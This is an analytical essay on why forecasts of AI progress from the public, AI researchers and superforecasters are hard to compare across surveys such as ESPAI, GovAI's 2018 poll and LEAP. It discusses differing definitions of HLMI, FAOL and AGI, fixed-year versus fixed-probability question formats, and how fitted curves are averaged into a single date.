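# Why public and expert forecasts of AI are hard to compare across surveys

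## The public has looked both faster and slower than the experts

For more than a decade, researchers have asked people to forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). Some questions concern a distant event, such as the day when machines do every task better than people. Others concern a quantity that researchers can measure later, such as the share of American working hours in which people use AI. Most respondents belong to one of three groups. Members of the public are ordinary adults who were not chosen for their knowledge of AI. Experts are chosen for their work on AI, but each survey defines them differently. Superforecasters are people who ranked among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

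Published comparisons disagree about whether the public expects faster or slower progress than the experts. In 2018 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The term, usually shortened to HLMI, means machines that do tasks better than people, and GovAI's definition required this for almost all economically relevant tasks. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026. In a separate 2016 survey of AI researchers, the matching date was 2061.

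By 2025 the order had reversed, and the public usually expected slower progress than the experts. In June of that year the Forecasting Research Institute began putting the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public about once a month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the public's median forecast for 2030 implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%, with no statistically significant difference in 9%. The gap remained in spring 2026, when the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the public's was 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

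The older pattern appeared in more than one survey. GovAI cites a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which AI experts also gave 2061, while readers of a news article about AI gave 2039. At least one recent result fits neither pattern. Karger and Kuusela (2026), in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, also put one set of questions to several groups. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that the AI experts and the public both leaned somewhat more towards rapid progress by 2030 than the superforecasters did.

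### The main surveys

Most of the numbers in dispute come from three efforts. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which covers only experts. The research group AI Impacts has run it since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Katja Grace and colleagues reported the first edition, the source of the 2061 date, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 edition, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals. AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

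GovAI's 2018 survey covers the American public and no experts, so any comparison has to borrow the experts from elsewhere.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, known as LEAP, of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and AI company staff. Of the three efforts, only LEAP lets readers compare groups that answered the same questions in the same format at the same time.

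### How to read a forecast

A respondent who gives HLMI a 54% chance of existing by 2028 is making a probability forecast. They think it is slightly more likely than not to arrive by then, and the forecast would not be proved wrong whether it arrives or not. We can only judge the forecaster over many such forecasts. If they are well calibrated, about 54 in 100 of the events they give a 54% chance should happen. The chance of arrival by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later, so a person's probabilities for successive years form a rising line called the cumulative curve.

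The 54% figure is the median answer that GovAI received for 2028, meaning the middle one when all 2,000 answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The median alone doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. A quarter of the Americans said 30% or less, and a quarter said 70% or more. The median respondent is also a different person from one question to the next, so a claim that "the median expert believes this and also that" may describe nobody. The mean can also differ from the median. For 2068 the median was 88% and the mean was 80%, because a minority of low answers pulled the mean down.

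A 50% date is the year by which the probability of an event reaches one half. A forecaster with a 50% date of 2040 thinks the event is as likely to happen by 2040 as it is to happen later or never. People often read the date as the year in which a group expects the event, which is a little too strong. Surveys can produce a 50% date in two ways. In a fixed-probability question, the organisers name the probability and the respondent gives the year. In a fixed-year question, the organisers name the year and the respondent gives the probability, and somebody must then convert the probabilities into a date.

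GovAI's 50% date of 2026 is an aggregate forecast, which means that analysts computed it from many people's answers. GovAI asked Americans only about fixed years. It fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the 2,000 curves and found where the average crossed 50%. The earliest year in the question was 2028, so the crossing point falls before any year that respondents had to consider, and its exact position depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Murphy and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for the same kind of backward extrapolation.

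### Why the order might have reversed

The simplest explanation is that beliefs changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The experts' beliefs certainly did. Before ChatGPT, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed people in 2019 who had answered in 2016 and found their HLMI forecasts stable. Portfolio lists the 50% dates for HLMI from successive editions of ESPAI as 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023) and 2042 (2024), a shift of 19 years, 17 of them since the 2022 edition.

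But the experts' shift to earlier dates cannot produce the reversal alone. Their latest date, 2042, is still sixteen years later than the 2026 that GovAI computed for the public. For the public to end up behind, its own dates must also have moved later. This may have happened, but LEAP offers only a weaker hint, that the public updates more slowly than the experts. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about how AI will rank among past technologies, on a scale that runs up to 10. The mean forecast rose by 0.20 points among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public.

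Differences between the questions may also explain the conflicting results. HLMI is a sweeping hypothetical, while most LEAP questions concern narrower events and have resolution criteria, which are stated rules for deciding later whether a forecast came true. ESPAI shows how much the choice of event can matter. In its 2024 edition, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. That 56-year gap between two similar-sounding milestones is larger than the 35-year gap between GovAI's public and the experts.

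GovAI considered this explanation for its own gap but doubted it, because the gap seemed too large to come from a difference in definition and a 2017 pilot survey had given similar results under the researchers' definition. Neither reason is very strong. The 56-year gap in ESPAI shows that definitions can produce large differences. The pilot's wording set the bar at the intelligence of an average human being, whereas GovAI elsewhere describes the researchers' definition as machines that beat all humans at all tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters but leave a substantial part unexplained. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and researchers checked and revised it.

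The people surveyed may differ too. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its public panel largely from participants who had put unusual effort into its earlier studies, while GovAI surveyed a broader sample of Americans. The experts also changed, from conference authors to a mixture that includes economists and think-tank staff. Knowledge and forecasting skill do not seem to change the public's answers much. The 195 people in GovAI's sample with a computer science or engineering degree gave somewhat lower probabilities (a median of 73% for 2068, against 88% for everyone), but still forecast much faster progress than the researchers did. When Murphy and colleagues split the public by forecasting accuracy in other studies, neither half systematically expected more progress than the other. Some other trait of the LEAP volunteers could still matter.

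Finally, the surveys summarize their results differently. GovAI's headline is one date, while the institute's is a tally of questions, which shows the direction of the differences but not their size. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's date for the eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts'. When asked how long a task AI would manage on the same benchmark by the end of 2026, the public gave a median of 3 hours and the experts 3.4. The tally counts both results as "the public expects less". The surveys also differ in weighting. Analysts often count some respondents more than others so that a sample matches the population in characteristics such as age and education. Murphy and colleagues weight the public's medians this way, but GovAI left the weights out of the calculation that produced the 2026 date.

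The reversal is hard to interpret because more than one of these explanations can be true at once. A real change in people's beliefs would look much the same in the published numbers as a change in the questionnaire.

### The argument behind each comparison

Whether the public looks faster or slower than the experts, the argument is that one group gave an earlier date and therefore expects AI sooner. That group usually did give an earlier date, but inferring its beliefs from the date requires several further assumptions, which authors seldom state.

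Murphy and colleagues list five difficulties that earlier surveys faced: unrepresentative samples, views that change over time, ambiguous questions, events too distant to check soon, and respondents with little time or reason to answer truthfully. These are reasons to distrust a single group's forecast, but an error that shifts both groups equally cancels out when they are compared. If a vague question makes everyone's forecast ten years earlier, for example, the order of the groups stays the same. An error that affects one group more than the other distorts the comparison, and it can come from features not on the list, such as the answer format.

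1. Both groups forecast the same event. GovAI asked about machines that outdo the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. The researchers whose date GovAI borrowed had a stricter definition in front of them.

2. Both groups answered in the same format and wording. Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can move the date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays fixed.

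3. The analysts treated non-answers alike. Some respondents don't know, and some think that the event will never come. In spring 2026 the median expert in LEAP put artificial general intelligence (AGI), there defined by a very demanding standard of professional work, at 2050. The question told respondents to assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. A group whose sceptics had to answer on that assumption will look faster than one whose sceptics could answer "never".

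4. Both groups made a similar effort and had similar reasons to be honest. In LEAP's first three rounds the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, whereas Murphy and colleagues note that earlier surveys mostly paid people simply for taking part.

5. The groups are what their names suggest. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest ESPAI and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. If the researchers who reply hold different views from those who ignore the email, the result is nonresponse bias, and "AI researchers" becomes a name for something narrower. Even a perfect sample would leave a question about the word "expert", since *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

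6. Both groups answered at the same time. GovAI set Americans of 2018 beside researchers of 2016, which probably did little harm in a quiet period. Two years would do a great deal now. LEAP's spring 2026 survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, and on 8 May METR, the organisation behind the eight-hour benchmark, published a result for a new model that had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was about what the median respondent in each group was forecasting for the end of December, so those who answered in the last three days could know something that the others did not.

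## What event the forecast is about

Two forecast dates are comparable only if they refer to the same event. Organisers of AI surveys usually give the event a short name, such as HLMI or AGI, and a definition of between one line and a short paragraph. The names do not reliably identify the event, because different surveys use the same name for different events, and ESPAI uses two names for what looks like a single event. Researchers' forecasts under those two names are decades apart.

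### The definitions in use

In ESPAI, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations. It arrives when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people.

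GovAI's definition of HLMI set a lower bar, comparing machines with the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Taken literally, the change in who machines are compared with matters more than the "almost". ESPAI compares them with people who do the work for a living, whereas the median human has never drafted a contract or removed an appendix and would do both badly.

For LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times the equivalent human labor to run. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals get better at their jobs. This definition sets a higher standard of human performance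 than HLMI does, at least if "human workers" in ESPAI means typical ones. Its other requirements are easier to meet, because it excludes physical work and allows the system to fail at one task in ten and to cost more than a person. Neither event implies the other, so the definitions alone don't determine which should come first.

The post that reports LEAP's results also gives a second definition in a footnote, which describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This replaces the 90th percentile with the best human, replaces the 90% threshold with a vaguer phrase, and drops the cost limit. The experts' median of 2050 presumably belongs to the longer definition, which appears beside the results and reads like the question itself. A reader who used the footnote's definition would attach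 the same date to a different event.

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, defines general AI by a list of tests. The more demanding of its two main questions requires a single system that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on fixed sets of exam questions and programming problems, and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. Forecasters there predict when a system will pass these tests, which may happen well before or well after a system could do anyone's job.

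Other polls define AGI in a single line. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the poll described AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. The description leaves open how wide the range must be. About 22% answered that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, whereas LEAP's median expert had said 2050 a few months earlier. The samples differ and the Cybernews sample is small, but the two definitions could explain much of that gap. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* treats the answers of those who think AGI has arrived as a sign of continuing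 disagreement over the definition. Alliancy's paraphrase is also looser than Playtech's, since it mentions the human level but leaves out the training. When a poll doesn't define AGI, each respondent uses their own definition, which can't be recovered from the answers.

Collections of published forecasts have a similar problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how the timelines of prominent researchers and company heads moved between 2023 and 2026. The title refers to all cognitive labor, the caption to most cognitive labor, and the label on the chart to AGI. A forecaster who thinks the last few percent of the work will be the hardest could place "most" and "all" many years apart.

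### HLMI and FAOL in ESPAI

The best evidence of how much a definition can change a forecast date comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which AI Impacts asked different groups of researchers from the same pool about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). In the 2023 edition, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. AI Impacts split both groups between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions and, like GovAI, averaged fitted curves. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have held nearly the same beliefs about the future, so a large difference between their dates must come almost entirely from the questions.

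The difference was very large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the 50% date at 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The other editions have similar gaps:

| Answers from | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL as a multiple of the wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
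| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The 2022 date for HLMI is a year later than the 2059 that AI Impacts first published, because the analysts changed their code and cleaned the data again. The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, which adds that the survey researchers still don't know why the dates differ so much.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has narrowed since 2022, from 104 years to 56, but HLMI itself has also moved closer. As the last column of the table shows, respondents thought FAOL was 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022 and 4.1 times as far away in 2024, so the gap has not narrowed in relative terms. One edition's phrasing can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical across the first three editions.

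The order of the dates is odd, as is the gap between them. If every occupation consists of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and its probability for any given year should be at least as high. But the researchers gave FAOL a lower probability. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

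The answers about FAOL also look less settled. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the median answers from 2016 as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Each number is double the last, which suggests a rough guess. Between 2022 and 2023 the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The FAOL shift was statistically significant among people who answered in years (p = 0.0052). The fixed-year questions usually stopped 50 years ahead, so for respondents who got those questions, the 2116 date, 93 years ahead, depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

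### Why researchers put FAOL so much later

AI Impacts says it does not know what causes the gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible causes, and the survey's other results are relevant to most of them.

One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a world war or a collapse in research funding could reasonably give FAOL a later date. But disruption would have to be very likely to explain the gap. In 2023 the combined forecast for HLMI was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the chance by 2037 was perhaps about 30%. The forecast for FAOL by 2037 was 10%. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event and a disruption would rule it out, respondents must on average have given disruption a two-in-three chance by 2037, since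 a third of 30% is 10%. If a disruption would only delay the event, the chance must be higher still.

In the 2024 edition, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18%, according to Portfolio. Smaller disasters could also disrupt science, so the condition may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

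Another possible explanation is the series of questions that came before FAOL. Respondents first estimated when machines could take over the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and finally gave a date for full automation. These questions could easily have pushed that date later, because full automation takes as long as the hardest job and respondents had just picked a hard one. HLMI also depends on the hardest task, but respondents in that group weren't asked to identify it.

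One result suggests that the HLMI group did not look very hard for difficult tasks. The 39 individual tasks in the 2023 survey included solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous problems with a million-dollar reward. The 50% date for that task was 2050, three years after the date for every task. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different sets of respondents, and such problems are arguably beyond most human workers too. But the gap fits the idea that people who read "every task" think of typical tasks. One weakness of the explanation is that a few warm-up questions would have to produce an unusually large effect. ESPAI can't show whether they did, because all the 2023 respondents who dated FAOL had gone through the series of questions first.

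Researchers may also have pictured different kinds of work. When testing its questions, AI Impacts had the impression that people might include physical work when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks. Two of its results are evidence against this. Respondents put the 50% date for installing the electrical wiring in a new home, a physical task, at 2040, which was 17 years away and earlier than their date for HLMI. And when the FAOL group named the last occupations to be automated, the largest category was computer and mathematical work with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). If robots' lack of dexterity were holding back FAOL, one would expect plumbers and carpenters near the top of that list.

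A broader version of the idea fits the responses better. A task sounds narrow, with a clear end, while an occupation also involves noticing what needs doing, deciding what to do first and answering for the result. Someone who thinks these parts of a job are the hardest to automate would name scientists and managers as the last to be automated, which is roughly what the respondents did. Computer scientists may also think their own work is especially difficult.

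Adoption is the last possible explanation for the gap. "High-level machine intelligence" sounds like a description of a machine, while "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a description of an economy, so respondents may have dated FAOL by when employers would actually replace people, although its definition specified feasibility. Adoption does usually lag behind invention, but here the lag would have to be about seventy years, for machines that are by definition both better and cheaper than the people they would replace. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations. If they don't, adoption can explain only a small part of the gap.

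These causes can add up, and the ESPAI design cannot separate them because the condition, the warm-up questions and the wording all changed together. Researchers may still have a view about when machines will outdo people, but many of them would probably give a different date if the question were reworded.

### Feasible, for sale, in use, agreed on

The word "can" in "AI can do this job" may refer to any of several events, which may happen years apart. For its 39 tasks, ESPAI uses the earliest of them. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, even if no such system exists yet. Respondents ignore whether any lab would choose to build one. This keeps business decisions out of the forecast, but nobody can observe the event. If researchers disagree about whether some lab could build such a system within a year, no measurement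 will settle it.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires the system to be commercially available. A system that a company built and kept for its own use would not count, nor would one that cost fifty times as much as a professional. Someone who expects labs to hold back their strongest systems should therefore forecast a later date for LEAP's AGI than for the capability alone.

Adoption depends on managers, laws and habits as well as on the technology. LEAP also has an adoption question, about the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. Portfolio reports a median forecast of 18% from experts and 10% from the public. A member of the public could think highly of the technology and still expect their employer to adopt it slowly, so the lower number may not reflect doubt about AI.

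The fourth event is agreement that AGI exists. LEAP respondents forecast whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and if so in which year. Organisers need some rule of this kind because the definition covers every non-physical occupation and no single test could check it. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution, meaning that a group's judgment decides the outcome. It is workable, but it makes the forecast depend on panelists' opinions as well as on what AI can do. Roughly 22% of Cybernews's respondents think AGI already exists. They could consistently answer "now" in a poll about existence and 2035 in LEAP if they expected the panel to take nine years to agree. A sceptic could even expect the panel to agree before AGI exists.

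Even the organisers can mix up these events. In another LEAP question, respondents predicted what share of the panel in 2030 would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the state of AI. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the "rapid" scenario a 23% chance. A reader objected in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* that nobody had been asked for that chance, and later noted that the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. These claims are very different. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" and the rest would pick something slower, the chance of a majority for "rapid" would be zero.

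Clear resolution criteria solve part of the problem. Everyone who forecasts a Metaculus question, or a result on METR's benchmark, is forecasting the same observable event, though they may still disagree about it. LEAP also asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is about as definite as such events get. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Surveys are meant to find disagreement like this, because it can't come from the definition. But a clear event may be a poor stand-in for what readers care about, since a system might solve a famous problem in mathematics and still be unable to run a small shop.

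### Could one person give both 2030 and 2060?

Imagine a researcher who gives Cybernews's one-line AGI an even chance by 2030 and FAOL an even chance by 2060. She thinks that AI will soon match a trained person across a wide range of desk work, but that a machine able to run a laboratory for years or rewire an old house will take another three decades. Her two answers are perfectly consistent. Machines that could do every occupation would certainly manage a wide range of intellectual tasks, so FAOL cannot arrive before the one-line AGI, but it can arrive any number of years after it. In general, if event B cannot happen without event A, then for every year *t*

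P(B by *t*) ≤ P(A by *t*).

A pair of dates breaks this rule only if the harder event comes earlier.

Suppose a forecaster answers both of ESPAI's questions, giving 2030 for HLMI and 2060 for FAOL. These dates seem inconsistent, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. She could reconcile them by arguing that an occupation contains something that is not a task, or by expecting the kind of disruption that respondents to the HLMI question were told to ignore. Either position is reasonable, but ESPAI's respondents never had to choose one, because each group dated only one of the events. The survey therefore shows that two random groups from one profession gave forecasts that fit together only under an assumption nobody asked them about, not that any individual researcher is inconsistent.

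Two people could agree on every detail of the coming decades and still give dates thirty years apart if one was asked about AGI under a one-line definition and the other about full automation of labor (FAOL). People who disagree can also appear to agree, as when an optimist gives 2040 for FAOL and a pessimist gives 2040 for AGI under the one-line definition.

### When the gap between groups is smaller than the gap between definitions

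The 35-year gap between the forecasts of GovAI's public sample and the researchers is smaller than the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts in any edition of ESPAI. A gap of that size cannot show which group expects faster progress when the two groups answered under different definitions. The Americans in GovAI's survey were asked about an easier event, so they should have given an earlier date, as they did, even if they held the same beliefs as the researchers.

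It is unknown how much earlier a forecast for "almost all tasks" would be than one for "every task", so it would be a mistake to subtract 69 years or any other figure from the ESPAI forecast. The 69-year gap in ESPAI is between its forecasts for tasks and for occupations. There is also no reason to think that members of the public react to a change of definition as conference authors do.

Comparing public and expert forecasts at a lower probability does little to reduce the relative effect of how the event is defined. In 2023, the 10% dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) were only ten years apart, but both dates were also much closer to the present. The wait was four years for HLMI and fourteen for FAOL, which is 3.5 times as long, compared with 3.9 times at the 50% mark.

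A small gap can still be informative if both groups answered the same question. In the 2023 edition, respondents whose undergraduate education was in Asia forecast HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. That is only about a sixth of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but a difference in definitions cannot explain it because all respondents had the same definition of HLMI. Experts and the public also answered the same question about LEAP's eight-hour software tasks, so differing definitions cannot explain the seven-year gap between their forecasts. METR's published results will also show who was right.

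The public and experts may read the same definition differently. Researchers seem to think they mostly agree with each other about HLMI. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their views on its timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot. They may be right, but people can understand a term differently without noticing. Survey organisers could check for this by randomly giving members of each group one of two definitions, as AI Impacts did with researchers. If the experts' date moved by decades between definitions and the public's hardly moved, the public would appear to expect slower progress than the experts under the easier definition and could appear to expect faster progress under the harder one. Which group seemed to expect faster progress would then depend on the definition the organisers chose.

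## Asking for a probability or for a year, and turning answers into one date

Two groups given the same definition can end up with different dates because one was asked for a year and the other for a probability. AI Impacts has tested this in each edition of ESPAI by randomly assigning half the researchers to each format.

### The same question in two formats

In ESPAI's fixed-probability version, researchers give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-year version, they give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. For other milestones, the last horizon is 50 years. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 40-year horizon was a mistake in an earlier edition, and AI Impacts kept it so that editions would stay comparable.

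Both versions of the question produce three pairs of a year and a probability, and someone with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to either one. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, she will write "20 years" beside 50% in one version and "50%" beside 20 years in the other.

In 2023, the combined forecast of researchers who named years reached 50% in 2040, 17 years away. For those who named probabilities, it reached 50% in 2057, 34 years away. The gap also appears in the unprocessed answers, which Adamczewski (2024) tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts published.

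| Fixed-probability question | Median answer | Fixed-year question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 5 | Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The formats share two probabilities, 10% and 50%, and at both the fixed-year wait is twice as long as the fixed-probability wait. The pattern also appears outside HLMI. Asked when machines could take over the job of a retail salesperson, the median fixed-year respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those who had to name a year for a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier.

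Fixed-year questions also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, by roughly twenty years for HLMI. That gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 editions, when the combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier after a very eventful year of AI progress. Question format doesn't explain that shift, because AI Impacts used both formats each time. Even the later 2023 figure, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022.

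A better test would ask the same person both versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method explains that each respondent gets the same format throughout, to reduce confusion, so ESPAI can't show whether individual researchers would contradict themselves or how they would resolve the contradiction.

### Why a year and a probability give different answers

Psychologists have compared similar formats on questions with known answers. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1999), found that people who gave a range for an unknown quantity were badly overconfident, with the true value falling outside the range much more often than their stated confidence allowed. People who instead judged the probability of a given statement were far less overconfident. Soll and Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), asked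 for quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight and found that some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Asking separately for the low end, the middle and the high end reduced the overconfidence. ESPAI's 10%, 50% and 90% questions are similar to this format.

A plausible explanation is that people asked to name a year start from a best guess and adjust too little, so their 10% and 90% years are too close to their 50% year. In the fixed-year format, which gives a year and asks for a probability, the starting point comes from the question. Someone whose own guess is 2035 has to consider 2063 even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself.

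This explains the FAOL answers fairly well. In the fixed-probability format, the median waits were 40 years for a 10% chance, 70 for 50% and 100 for 90%. The 90% year was only two and a half times as far away as the 10% year, which is a narrow range for an event so hard to date. In the fixed-year format, the median chances were 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20 and 10% at 50. The formats nearly agree on when the chance reaches 10% (40 years against 50), but the fixed-probability answers rise steeply after that.

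Overly narrow ranges explain the HLMI answers less well. They should make the year given for a 10% chance too late, if anything, but the median fixed-probability respondent put it 5 years away, half the wait in the fixed-year answers. Something seems to make all the years earlier. Perhaps people who name years choose small round numbers, while people who name probabilities start low for an unfamiliar event and raise their estimate cautiously. ESPAI doesn't test either idea.

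The experiments also don't settle which format to believe. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), Abbas and colleagues tested both formats as ways to elicit a person's whole cumulative probability curve. Fixing the values and asking for probabilities did slightly but consistently better, and most participants preferred it. This is a mild reason to lean towards the later ESPAI dates, but a small advantage in such an experiment is weak evidence about forecasts of events decades away. AI Impacts says it doesn't know which format is more accurate, and it gives them equal weight.

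All of ESPAI's evidence comes from researchers, and GovAI asked its public sample only about fixed years, so neither survey shows how the format affects lay people. They may have less practice with probabilities and could react more strongly. If they react as researchers do, the gap between the two groups is wider than it looks. The researchers' 2061 date mixes both formats, and fixed-year answers alone would have given a later date, more than 35 years after the public's. The difference in format therefore can't explain why the public's forecast looked earlier in 2018, unless lay people react in the opposite direction.

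### How AI Impacts gets from three answers to one date

The analysts first clean the answers. In 2023, 196 people gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible, and AI Impacts removed those answers. Some people wrote a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, so the analysts subtracted 2023. They recorded "never" or "infinity" as 100,000,000 years.

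They then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, in which the chance of arrival at time *t* is proportional to

t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ).

The number *k* sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. A computer finds the *k* and θ that minimise the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the three answers. For someone who gives the three median answers from the table (10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50), a gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits closely, reaching 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 53. Other people's answers fit much worse, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through any two sensible points but usually not through three.

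Next, the analysts average the curves, as GovAI did, by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. The published 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Respondents never see the curves fitted to their answers, and the published date may be one that none of them gave.

A survey can report its result as a date or as a wait, and the two can give different impressions of change. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the wait for HLMI had fallen by eight years since 2016, from 45 to 37. The date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059, because six years had passed between the surveys.

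### The average curve and the median person

The 2047 date from the 2023 survey is not the median of the researchers' 50% dates, though Sarma and colleagues write that the survey "puts the median at 2047" and many people describe the date that way.

Suppose three people expect HLMI, with 50% dates 5, 10 and 200 years away. Give each of them the simplest curve, the exponential, in which the chance that the event still hasn't happened halves every *m* years:

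F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

Here *m* is the person's own 50% wait. The median of the three waits is 10 years. The average curve behaves differently:

| Years from now | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 29% | 2% | 27% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 3% | 43% |
| 13.5 | 85% | 61% | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 94% | 75% | 7% | 59% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 97% | 16% | 71% |

The average probability reaches 50% after about 13.5 years. The sceptic adds almost nothing to it, so the other two probabilities must average well above 50%. Her exact answer makes little difference, since the average would still reach 50% after 14.5 years if she were certain that HLMI would never come. The mean of the three waits, by contrast, is 72 years, and it rises without limit as her answer grows.

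Averaging forecasters' probability curves can also give an earlier 50% date than taking the median. If three forecasters put that date 5, 100 and 200 years away, the median is 100 years, but the average curve reaches 50% after about 56 years. By then the first forecaster is almost certain, which alone brings the average to about 33%. The average was also earlier for ESPAI's HLMI question. In the fixed-probability format, the median researcher put the 50% date 20 years away, while the average curve reached 50% at 17 years. In the fixed-year format, the median chance reached 50% at 40 years and the average curve at 34.

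Nobody who analyses ESPAI averages the raw years that respondents give, because a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. In the fixed-probability format, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years. Fewer than 400 people answered in that format, so about three answers of 100,000,000 years would be enough to produce that mean.

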